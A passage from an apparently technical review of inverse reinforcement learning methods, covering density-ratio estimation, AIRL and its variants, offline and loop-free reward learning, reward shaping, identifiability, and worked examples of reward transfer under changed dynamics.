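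V-IRL could use such a chain within a round by resampling trajectories from the running model according to their weights and interpolating between them and the demonstrations. Each round would then add several logits. One risk is that each classifier trains only near its own pair of data sets, but computing the reward requires evaluating all of them on the same trajectory. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments and suspected that the shared network helped. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the chain of binary classifiers with multinomial logistic regression, which distinguishes several distributions at once.

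Most recent successors replace the chain with a continuous path of densities and learn how the log density at each point changes along it. Adding up the changes gives the log ratio. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* that the choice of path matters a great deal with learned networks, although in theory every smooth path gives the same answer. Their method fits the path to the data by minimising the variance of these changes. On a 160-dimensional problem with a true value of 40 nats, it estimated 40.6, while five fixed paths gave between 31.5 and 41.7.

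Evaluating such a ratio normally takes many steps along the path, which would take a lot of compute inside a reward. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) aims to estimate the ratio more directly, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* approximates the sum over the whole path in one step. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026), which tracks the ratio along simulated paths, reports that numerical instability can still occur when the distributions have little or no overlap, particularly in high dimensions. The classifier-based and path-based remedies also need samples from both distributions, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* notes, so they cannot replace the sampling policy.

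### Warning signs

| Problem | What to look for | When the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fits the running model poorly | A low effective sample size, or a few samples with most of the weight | The trajectories that deserve the largest weights may be missing from the batch |
| The policy misses a route | Held-out demonstrations with a high cumulative reward but a very low density under the policy | It cannot find routes that are absent from the demonstrations |
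| The kernel bandwidth is too small | Held-out demonstrations with much lower kernel density than the demonstrations used to build the estimate, leaving out each one's own kernel | Near-duplicate demonstrations can hide the gap |
| The kernel bandwidth is too large | Most kernel samples with weights near zero | In early rounds, the running model itself may be wrong |
| The expert and the model barely overlap | Near-perfect accuracy on held-out data, with logits that differ widely between random seeds | Seeds can agree because they share the same regularisation |

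The first check can be badly optimistic. For Gaussians three standard deviations apart, the long-run formula gives one effective sample out of 8,000, but the check gives a few dozen on a typical batch of that size because the batch contains few of the rare trajectories with the largest weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a second version, N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence from the weights to equal weights, which reacts less to one extreme weight. If one sample out of 1,000 carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the usual measure is 4 and the KL version is 63. The usual measure is never higher than the KL version, so it is safer for detecting too few effective samples.

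Another check is whether exp φₜ averages to 1 over samples from the running model, as the true ratio p/qₜ does under qₜ. In the example with means 0 and 10, even the exact log ratio gives an average of almost zero on 10,000 samples, because the trajectories that would raise it to 1 are too rare to appear. An average far below 1 therefore means either that the logit is wrong or that the batch is too small to confirm it. In both cases it is better to add intermediate distributions or improve the starting model before adding the logit to the reward.

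## Moving from whole trajectories to single steps

Even with perfect samples, V-IRL's sum gives only one score for each complete trajectory. That score approximates the expert's log density. When actions have random outcomes, this density depends on the environment as well as the expert.

### Reward mixed with luck

The log density of an expert trajectory splits into three parts:

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log π_E(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

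The middle sum reflects the expert's choices. The last one reflects luck, since it measures how likely the outcomes of those choices were.

Suppose a driver takes a tunnel and a ferry equally often. The tunnel always takes the same time. The ferry leaves at once on 90% of days, and on the other 10% the driver has to wait.

| Trajectory | Probability | Log density |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0.50 | −0.69 |
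| Ferry, no wait | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| Ferry, wait | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The gap between V-IRL's scores for leaving at once and waiting would measure the ferry's punctuality, not how much the driver minds waiting. V-IRL would score an immediate departure log 9 ≈ 2.20 higher than a wait. If the ferry were late on 90% of days and the driver still took it half the time, V-IRL would instead score the wait 2.20 higher.

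The error also affects decisions. A ferry trip scores −1.02 on average, 0.33 below the tunnel, and this gap is exactly the entropy of the ferry's outcome. An agent that maximises the expected score would therefore always take the tunnel, although the driver has no preference. With an entropy bonus for actions (α = 1), it would take the ferry 42% of the time. A bonus for the entropy of whole trajectories would cancel the penalty, but only while the ferry's punctuality stays the same.

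Freymuth and colleagues did not encounter this problem because their tasks have no random outcomes. In the planning task, a trajectory is the list of angles the walker chooses.

One remedy is to compare the expert only with policies that act in the same environment. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, build on the fact that the dynamics then cancel from the density ratio:

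log(p(τ)/q(τ)) = Σₜ [log π_E(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

V-IRL could use this by starting from a real policy π₀. Its logits should then add up to Σₜ (log π_E − log π₀), which has no term for luck. Adding this sum to Σₜ log π₀, rather than to the full log density of π₀'s trajectories, leaves Σₜ log π_E as the reward. If V-IRL started from a uniform distribution instead, the logits would have to model how punctual the ferry is.

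In the method of Barde and colleagues, the trainable part of the discriminator is itself a policy π̃, and the logit is Σₜ (log π̃ − log π), where π is the current policy. After training, π̃ replaces π, so the method needs no reinforcement learning. Adding this logit to Σₜ log π gives Σₜ log π̃, so the running total can always be written using only the latest policy. Earlier discriminators don't need to be stored, but the total can be only as complex as one policy network allows. For continuous actions, the policy is a single Gaussian per state.

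Researchers have also tried classifying short windows of a trajectory. This assumes that the expert and the policy are equally likely to start a window in any given state, which is generally true only once the policy matches the expert. AIRL's single-step discriminator makes the same assumption.

The version of AIRL with a shaping term can reintroduce some randomness from the environment, because that term uses the sampled next state. When the dynamics are random, Fu and colleagues describe this version's output as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the split into reward and shaping approximate.

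### A bound on the divergence for single steps

Arenz and Neumann derive a reward for single steps by extending the argument behind EIM, which lowers an upper bound on the reverse KL. Let p(s, a) and q_π(s, a) be the frequencies with which the expert and a policy π, respectively, visit each state-action pair, with later steps discounted by γ. They aim to reduce KL(q_π‖p).

If the reward is the ideal logit for the old policy, log(p(s, a)/q_old(s, a)), an agent that only maximises it can fail to match the expert. At the junction where the expert turns left 80% of the time and the old policy 50%, the logits are 0.47 for left and −0.92 for right, so the agent will always turn left. Adversarial methods avoid this by taking small policy steps.

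Non-adversarial imitation learning (NAIL), the framework that Arenz and Neumann propose, instead penalises distance from the old policy. Let K(π) be the KL divergence from the new policy's distribution over whole episodes to the old policy's. NAIL aims to raise

B(π) = (average of log(p/q_old) over q_π) − K(π)

Any policy with a higher B than the old one also has a lower reverse KL to the expert. The proof follows that of EIM's bound, with whole episodes in place of mixture components. The exact objective, −KL(q_π‖p), is the same average minus KL(q_π‖q_old). This KL term is at most K(π), because a single step carries no more information about which policy produced it than the whole episode does. B(π) therefore never exceeds −KL(q_π‖p), and the two are equal for the old policy.

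The reverse KL therefore falls in every round that improves the bound. Since it cannot go below zero, its values converge. Arenz and Neumann conclude that if the discriminator is ideal in every round, the policy reaches a stationary point of the reverse KL.

The dynamics cancel from K(π) as well, leaving the expected total of log π(a | s) − log π_old(a | s) over an episode. Arenz and Neumann turn this into an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem with the reward

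r(s, a) = log(p(s, a)/q_old(s, a)) + log π_old(a | s)

At the junction, the reward is 0.47 + log 0.5 = log 0.8 for left and −0.92 + log 0.5 = log 0.2 for right. Fully optimising this reward then gives the expert's 80/20 split in one round.

AIRL learns this same reward. Its discriminator has the logit f − log π_old, and the ideal logit is log(p/q_old), so an ideal f equals r. AIRL then trains its policy on f plus entropy, as NAIL does. Arenz and Neumann therefore call AIRL an instance of their framework and conclude that it does not need small policy updates.

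### A missing factor in the guarantee

That last conclusion does not hold in general, because the step from K(π) to the reward loses a factor. If an episode continues with probability γ after each step, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. K(π) is a total over the episode, so it is 1/(1 − γ) times the average per step, but Arenz and Neumann's equations use the average itself. Restoring the factor and rescaling gives

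r(s, a) = (1 − γ) · log(p(s, a)/q_old(s, a)) + log π_old(a | s)

The logit now has a step weight of 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 for a typical discount of 0.99.

An extreme example shows why the factor matters. The agent chooses left or right once and stays on that side for the rest of the episode. The discount is 0.9, and the expert goes left 50% of the time, while the old policy goes left 60% of the time. Every step on the left has the logit log(0.5/0.6) ≈ −0.18, and the discount weights sum to ten, so the total correction is ten times too large. A policy fully optimised on AIRL's reward goes left only 2.5% of the time, and the reverse KL rises from 0.020 to 0.575. If the logit is multiplied by 0.1, the policy goes left 50% of the time after one round.

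The overshoot is smaller in tasks where an action soon stops affecting which states the agent visits. Small policy updates prevent it, because at the old policy the gradient of AIRL's objective equals that of the negative reverse KL. NAIL therefore still explains what AIRL's f represents and why a policy that matches the expert is a fixed point, but it does not show that AIRL can safely optimise its policy to completion in every round.

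### AIRL's reward as an unrolled sum

Combining the equations of Arenz and Neumann with those of Freymuth and colleagues shows that AIRL's single network and V-IRL's sum of discriminators represent closely related rewards.

Let φᵢ be the ideal logit in round i, which compares the expert with policy πᵢ. AIRL's reward is then fᵢ = log πᵢ + φᵢ. If the next policy is exactly soft-optimal for fᵢ, its log-probability is the soft advantage:

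log πᵢ₊₁(a | s) = fᵢ(s, a) + γE[Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s)

where Vᵢ is the soft value function for fᵢ. The last two terms are potential shaping, averaged over next states. Adding the next logit gives the next reward:

fᵢ₊₁(s, a) = fᵢ(s, a) + φᵢ₊₁(s, a) + γE[Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s)

After T rounds, this unrolls to

f_T(s, a) = f₀(s, a) + φ₁(s, a) + … + φ_T(s, a) + γE[W(s′)] − W(s)

with W = V₀ + … + V_{T−1}. AIRL's reward therefore equals its starting reward plus all later logits and the accumulated shaping. With the corrected step weight, the same derivation multiplies each logit by 1 − γ.

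V-IRL's update appears as a special case when the discount is zero. The term with the next state disappears, and Vᵢ(s) becomes the log of the average of exp φᵢ over the policy's actions, which is V-IRL's log Zᵢ. The policy update reduces to

log πᵢ₊₁ = log πᵢ + φᵢ − log Zᵢ

With a single starting state and a whole trajectory as the action, this is exactly V-IRL's update. The step weight 1 − γ also equals one, matching V-IRL's use of full-weight logits.

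In the left-right example, where the discount is not zero, shaping moves the whole penalty for going left to the step where the agent makes its choice. At the corrected weight, f₀ is −0.529 for choosing left and −0.018 for every later step on that side. One round later, the policy matches the expert, the new logit is zero, and f₁ is log 0.5 ≈ −0.693 for the choice and zero afterwards. The discounted total is −0.693 for both f₀ and f₁.

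The unrolling requires exact policy optimisation in every round. AIRL normally takes only a few policy steps, so log πᵢ₊₁ is not exactly the soft advantage of fᵢ, and the formula has a remainder. Full optimisation at full weight removes the remainder but may make the policy overshoot.

The formula also explains how AIRL can discard old discriminators. The policy retains the effect of the earlier logits, and the current discriminator learns what is still missing. A simple policy retains this effect poorly. For example, if the logits favour two separate actions in the same state, a single Gaussian cannot represent both, and the next discriminator has to learn the difference again. V-IRL avoids this loss because it keeps the old discriminator networks.

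### Learning without running the policy

AIRL needs fresh samples from each new policy, so it cannot learn from recordings alone. Arenz and Neumann therefore derive an offline version of NAIL, O-NAIL. It builds on ValueDICE, a 2020 method by Kostrikov and colleagues that estimates the density ratio without running the policy.

ValueDICE writes the log ratio ν as the difference between the values of successive steps:

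ν(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. Averaged over the policy's discounted visits, the intermediate values cancel, leaving 1 − γ times the average Q at the start of an episode. The program can therefore estimate the policy's side of the loss from starting states alone, and uses the demonstrations for everything else.

ValueDICE trains Q and the policy against each other. O-NAIL instead fits Q while holding the old policy fixed, then fits a new policy to

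π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp Q(s, a)

where Q is now the ordinary, unregularised value function for the reward log(p/q_old). This works because the later log π_old rewards and entropy bonuses cancel exactly, so only the current step's log π_old remains. The missing factor affects this update too, and the corrected version uses exp((1 − γ) Q).

Arenz and Neumann tested O-NAIL and ValueDICE on four simulated tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) using up to 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Both methods started from a behaviour-cloned policy. O-NAIL appeared to outperform ValueDICE and plain behaviour cloning.

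It did so with three to four orders of magnitude more updates per round, according to Arenz and Neumann. The best settings on HalfCheetah were as follows.

| Updates per round | ValueDICE | O-NAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | 10,000 |
| Q-function | 5 | 1,000 |

The ratio is 10,000 for the policy but only 200 for the Q-function. These settings suggest that NAIL can tolerate much larger policy changes in practice, at least from a good start on these tasks. They don't confirm the general guarantee, since the left-right example is a counterexample to it.

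Arenz and Neumann caution that they were not trying to show a practical advantage. Neither method used regularisation, which can matter a great deal for adversarial methods. ValueDICE had outperformed behaviour cloning offline in its original experiments.

When started from a random policy with the same settings, O-NAIL failed to learn, whereas ValueDICE performed about as well as before. Arenz and Neumann attribute the failure to poor overlap between the expert's data and the policy's. After 1,000 updates, the estimated ratio has a sharp boundary between the two, with no useful slope to guide the policy. ValueDICE makes only five updates, which acts as early stopping. O-NAIL's large steps therefore work only if behaviour cloning has already brought the policy close to the expert.

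### Trust-region reward optimisation

Another way to avoid the adversarial game is to return to maximum likelihood without solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward. Single-loop methods do this by alternating one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) points out that these gradient steps can lower the likelihood if they are too large.

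Its theoretical method, TRRO, holds the policy fixed while it searches for a better reward r. The search uses a surrogate for the log-likelihood:

L_old(r) = (expert's expected return under r) − (old policy's expected return under r, plus its entropy)

At the old reward, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true log-likelihood. At other rewards it can be too high, because the old policy is no longer optimal. The paper proves that the excess is at most Cε, where ε is the largest change in reward at any state-action pair and C is a constant. TRRO picks the reward that maximises L_old(r) − Cε, then trains a new policy until it is optimal for that reward. This ensures that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls from one round to the next.

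The penalty is so large that it makes this guarantee useless. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing rewards by at most ε can raise the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The constant C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. The penalty for any change therefore exceeds the gain, and the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, C is about 2.7 billion, while the surrogate can gain at most 200 per unit of reward change.

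A penalty on the square of the change would avoid this, because it would be very small for small changes. In the one-shot setting, where the agent picks a whole trajectory, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the surrogate exceeds the true log-likelihood by at most ε²/2.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, penalises the overall size of the reward change on a batch of expert and policy samples, rather than using C. The penalty's coefficient rises when the reward changes by much more than a target amount and falls when it changes by much less. Several rounds of policy training follow each reward update.

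PIRO learned from a single demonstration in each of the tasks below. The scores are average returns over five runs.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5926.2 | 5501.0 | 3632.8 | 12266.1 |
| PIRO | 5967.2 | 5954.9 | 3362.0 | 12587.4 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | 5382.5 | 5573.4 | 3316.4 | 11873.2 |
| GAIL | 996.9 | 508.4 | 3535.7 | 1298.8 |
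| AIRL | 991.4 | 281.4 | 13.5 | 2251.4 |

The single-loop method already achieved most of the improvement over AIRL, and PIRO's controlled reward updates added 1% to 11%. AIRL scored far worse relative to the expert here than in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used 50 demonstrations and different versions of the tasks, so these scores are better evidence about learning from one demonstration than about AIRL in general. PIRO was also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL, and it still needs fresh samples from the environment.

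With ten demonstrations, PIRO scored 254.0 on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. This was the best result of any method, but far below the expert's 1062.5.

### Learning the reward in one pass

Offline methods can avoid the loop between reward and policy altogether. The expert's action probabilities already contain its soft advantages, so a program can estimate them once and then look for a reward that would produce them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes this approach. It first fits log π_E(a | s) with a classifier. Any reward of the form

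r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

explains those probabilities, whatever the function V. To choose one, the method requires the reward to have a given average g(s) over the actions of a reference policy μ. V is then the ordinary value function of μ for the reward g − log π_E, which standard regressions can estimate from recorded data. Actions with very small estimated probabilities make the logarithm unstable, so the program may need to impose a minimum.

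Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, handle continuous actions with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. Such a policy learns the gradient of log π_E(a | s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert and a uniform reference policy, this equals the gradient of Q(s, a)/α. The method, LFIRL, runs the following steps once each:

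1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations.
2. Fit a Q-network whose gradient matches the diffusion policy's, with an extra loss that keeps expert actions above slightly altered ones.
3. Fit a soft value network V to the Q-network by regression.
4. Estimate an offset b(s) for each state, add it to Q and refit V.
5. Compute Q(s, a) − γV(s′) on recorded transitions and fit a reward network to the results.

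The offset is necessary because adding any function b of the state to Q leaves its action gradients unchanged. Adding b to both Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −b, so the expert's actions cannot determine b. LFIRL chooses an offset that keeps the implied rewards small and sets the value of terminal states to zero. The unrestricted version of AIRL ends up with an offset that makes V zero everywhere. In LFIRL's experiments, leaving out the offset consistently made the results worse.

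On six maze and robot manipulation tasks, LFIRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor, including the time to train the diffusion policy. Its recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for single-loop maximum likelihood and 0.66 for AIRL. Performance fell with fewer demonstrations, because the Q-network relies on examples near the expert's actions. LFIRL never runs a policy during training, but it uses a data set collected earlier by running the reference policy.

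Action gradients may also reveal little about how often an expert uses each of several distinct habits. Suppose an expert steers left 80% of the time and right 20%, and its action distribution has narrow peaks at −3 and +3. Near each peak, the gradient is almost the same as with a 50/50 split. LFIRL's extra loss does not help, since it compares each expert action only with nearby ones. The noisier stages of the diffusion model blur the peaks together, so they carry some information about the peaks' relative weights, but Chen and colleagues do not specifically test whether the reward recovers those weights. A discriminator measures them more directly because its logit depends on how often the expert takes each action.

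Other recent work makes different trade-offs. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) also learns from recordings without training an explicit policy, but still fits the Q-function and the reward in a two-level procedure. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) notes that energy-based models, which represent the reward directly, avoid adversarial training but need computationally intensive MCMC sampling to estimate the normalising constant.

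## Finding which part of the reward is determined, and whether it transfers

LFIRL and the classification method both have to choose a function of the state that the demonstrations do not determine. Every choice gives the same behaviour in the environment where the expert acted, but under different dynamics a wrong choice can make the agent do the opposite of what the expert wanted.

### Two rooms and two buttons

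An agent moves between a left room and a right room. From either room, the blue button leads to the right room and the red button leads to the left room. Each step in the right room earns 1, each step in the left room earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to press blue every time, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the right room and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the left.

Now use these two values as the potential Φ and work out the shaped reward for each room and button.

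| Room | Button | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Blue | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Left | Red | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| Right | Blue | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Right | Red | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9 |

The shaped reward no longer depends on the room and only penalises pressing the red button. With the original wiring, it still leads to the best policy. If someone swaps the wires, the best policy is to press red, which is still worth 10 from the right room. An agent trained on the shaped reward keeps pressing blue, so it earns 1 for its first step in the right room and then stays in the left room permanently.

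Unrestricted AIRL learns a reward of this kind, because its f converges to the expert's soft advantage. An entropy-regularised expert with α = 1 also has a gap of 0.9 between the buttons, so it presses blue 71% of the time. In both rooms, f converges to log 0.71 ≈ −0.34 for blue and log 0.29 ≈ −1.24 for red.

Storing the shaped reward by room and button causes the damage, because the stored values depend on the old wiring. If the program instead computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the room the agent enters, the shaping is harmless after the swap too, because the theorem of Ng and colleagues then applies to the new dynamics.

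### AIRL's split into reward and shaping

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. To learn one, they write AIRL's f as

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h is meant to account for the shaping. Training is the same as before, and g is the part to transfer to a new environment.

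In the two-room example, f must be −0.34 when the next room is the right one and −1.24 when it is the left one. Only the term γh(s′) can produce this difference of 0.9, so h must be higher by 1 for the right room. Since f doesn't depend on the current room, g − h must be the same for both rooms, so g is also higher by 1 for the right room. Therefore g equals the true reward up to a constant.

Splitting f into g and h helps only if g does not depend on the action. Otherwise, setting g = f and h = 0 fits the demonstrations equally well. Restricting g to states rules out this solution, while h still lets the discriminator fit the advantage.

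Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the optimal value plus a constant. The proof also requires a "decomposability condition", which holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

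The condition fails for a courier who alternates between a depot and one of two customers. The customers are linked, because the depot leads to both, but no place leads to both the depot and a customer. Suppose customer A is worth 1, customer B and the depot are worth 0, and the discount is 0.9. Raising the depot's reward to 1.9 does not change the courier's behaviour, because the courier is at the depot on every other step whichever customer they choose. If a new rule lets the courier wait at the depot, the true reward still favours visiting A, but the altered reward favours waiting forever. Demonstrations with waiting allowed would have distinguished the two rewards, because the depot would then lead to both itself and the customers.

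Fu and colleagues also state that the condition is enough when outcomes are random, but it isn't. Two state-only rewards r and r′ explain the same behaviour whenever

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s) for every action a

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. With deterministic outcomes, all the states reachable in one step from a given state must then have the same potential, and because the states are linked, the potential must be the same everywhere. With random outcomes, only the averages have to be equal. For example, if both buttons are disconnected and the agent lands in a random room at each step, the expert presses buttons at random regardless of the rooms' rewards. Any state-only reward then fits, even though the two rooms are linked. The correct condition is that a potential must be constant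 if, in every state, its expected next value is the same for all actions.

They also give a theorem that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds if the reward is a function of the state and action, but they claim it for rewards that can also depend on the next state. Adding shaping computed from the actual next state gives a counterexample, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics.

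The leftover constant can also change which behavior is optimal. If the agent can end an episode by reaching a goal, adding 1 to the reward at every step may make it stay away from the goal. The guarantee therefore suits tasks of fixed or infinite length.

### The transfer tests of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward, while the version with actions learned a shaped one. In two harder tests, they trained a new policy on each learned reward in a changed environment. The first used the maze in which the opening moves from the left to the right of the wall. In the second, a four-legged "ant" robot learns to run forwards, and the test environment disables and shrinks its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

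| What they transferred | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, with actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, with actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, training with it produced 41% of the score achieved with the true reward, but no other learned reward made the robot move forwards. The original ant runs sideways, whereas the disabled one learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that was not in any demonstration.

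AIRL scored lower in the training environment when its reward ignored actions. On Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for the version with actions. The difference was smaller on the intact ant, 1089.3 against 1238.6. In the continuous control tasks, g was a linear function and h was a small neural network. A linear g has limited capacity to encode the old route or gait, so its simplicity may have helped the transfer as much as separating g from h did.

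The result held up when other researchers repeated the experiment. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that state-only AIRL scored −8.87 in the maze and 111.7 on the disabled ant. Its own method, which adds a learned weight for each state to the maximum-entropy framework, scored −8.82 and 298.1.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested transfer on Arctic shipping routes by training new agents on frozen rewards and measuring how often they reached goals held out from training. They succeeded in 59% of episodes with an unsplit AIRL reward and 81% with the state-only g of the split version, compared with 9% for an agent acting at random. Agents trained on a frozen GAIL discriminator succeeded in 62%, though this result varied by about 11 percentage points between runs. It suggests that real discriminators keep some of the signal an ideal one would lose.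 The study concludes that the form of the reward and stable optimisation matter most for transfer.

### Re-examinations of failed transfers

Several researchers have found that AIRL's rewards transfer badly, particularly when they replaced its policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traced the failures to this replacement. They compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data, on three transfers between mazes and two between ants, one of them to an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best, and did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly in the new environment with either optimiser.

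Their explanation is that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a policy-dependent term in the learned reward. The derivation assumes that the expert maximises return alone while the learner maximises return plus entropy. If both maximise return plus entropy, as AIRL's theory assumes, this term cancels.

A more likely cause is that SAC counts the entropy twice. AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus. Once the policy matches the expert, this reward is zero everywhere, and SAC's own bonus then pushes the policy back towards random behaviour. At the junction where the expert turns left 80% of the time, a policy trained with an extra bonus of α = 1 ends up turning left 67% of the time. In a longer task, the mismatch also changes how often the policy visits each state, which adds the log(p(s)/q(s)) term described earlier to f. Because this term depends only on the state, it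 becomes part of g, and the state-only restriction doesn't remove it.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the same combination of optimisers for a different reason. They argue that reusing old data requires importance weights, which make the updates noisier. Standard SAC doesn't use importance weights, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. The experimental finding is better supported than either explanation.

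Both papers also replace the decomposability condition with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the expert's policy:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. This holds when there is exactly one set of states in which the expert eventually stays. As an example that meets the old condition but fails the new one, Zhang and colleagues give three states, in which the middle state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3 and the outer two lead only to themselves.

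The rank condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. The disconnected-buttons example satisfies it, even though any state-only reward fits that example. The three-state example fails it, but if a different action leads to each of the three destinations, the expert's choices reveal what every state is worth. The error comes from averaging the equation for r′ − r over the expert's actions, which drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately. For any discount below 1, the averaged equation has a solution whatever r′ − r is, so it rules out no rewards.

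Zhang and colleagues also prove that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy the rank condition, and conclude that AIRL's framework is not what limits transfer. But their basic model lets every state lead to every other in one step, unlike a maze, where the agent moves only to neighbouring squares. The condition also doesn't guarantee that g is determined, so the fact that it is common is weak evidence that a reward will transfer.

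### Discriminators that forget

A new agent can also fail to learn from a recovered reward in the original environment. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, attribute this to forgetting. By the end of training, the discriminator has spent many rounds comparing the expert with policies that are nearly as good. It may no longer distinguish the expert's behaviour from the random behaviour of a new agent. Fu and colleagues had already partly countered this problem by also training each discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

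Luo and colleagues instead use an ensemble of the discriminators from the whole training run as the reward. Suppose the expert turns left 80% of the time, and the policy turns left 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time over four rounds. In the last round the policy matches the expert, so the ideal discriminator gives both turns the same logit. Averaging the logits over all four rounds gives a gap of 0.73 in favour of left, about half the true gap of 1.39. The average still ranks left above right, but its scale depends on how long the policy spent at each stage.

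Their method, DARL, also tries to remove shaping without restricting the reward to states. It trains separate encoders for states and actions to carry as little information as possible about the next state, so that the discriminator cannot predict where an action leads. But some of that information can also matter for the reward. In a maze, the agent's position predicts its next position and also shows whether it has reached the goal. An encoding that revealed nothing about the next state would hide this too, so the method has to compromise. On four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, DARL's rewards agreed better with the true reward than those of competing adversarial methods.

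Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the adversarial game so that the final reward can train a policy from scratch. The key idea in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is that a policy trained only a little way towards a new reward can be fully optimal for a smaller change of reward. This is easy to check when the agent chooses a whole trajectory at once. Suppose the old policy is optimal for R with an entropy bonus, the proposed reward is R + δ, and training subtracts β times the KL divergence from the old policy. The resulting policy is

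log π(x) = R(x) + δ(x)/(1 + β) + constant

With β = 4, the policy is exactly optimal for the reward R + δ/5. Storing that reward keeps the reward and policy consistent without solving a full reinforcement learning problem each round. Diwan and colleagues report rewards that generalise to changed dynamics.

V-IRL's sum also addresses forgetting, since it keeps the earlier corrections. But summing discriminators doesn't remove shaping or any other ambiguity in the demonstrations. Each discriminator is trained only on samples from the expert and the model, so two rewards that give the expert the same distribution over trajectories also give the same ideal logits in every round. At most, adding discriminators brings the total closer to the expert's log density.

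Whether that total transfers depends on how trajectories are represented. In the planning task, a trajectory is a list of angles, so adding obstacles doesn't change the path each list describes. If the walker's steps became twice as long, the same angles would lead somewhere else, but the sum would still favor them, just as the shaped reward still favors the blue button. Unrolling AIRL's reward into a sum doesn't help either, because the sum includes the accumulated shaping.

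### What one environment determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, even when an entropy-regularised expert's policy and the dynamics are known exactly, the reward is determined only up to one free number per state. These numbers make up the function that LFIRL and the classification method have to choose. A maze with 49 squares and five actions per square has 245 rewards to find. The expert's action probabilities supply 196 independent numbers, because the five in each square must add up to one, so 49 unknowns remain, one for each square.

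There is more ambiguity if the reward also depends on which state an action leads to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour then reveals only the average reward over the possible next states. Suppose a ferry passenger has to wait on 10% of days. A reward of −10 for waiting and 0 for leaving at once averages −1, as does a reward of −1 in both cases, so the passenger makes the same choices under either reward. If the ferry starts running late on 90% of days, the averages become −9 and −1, and the two rewards can lead to different choices.

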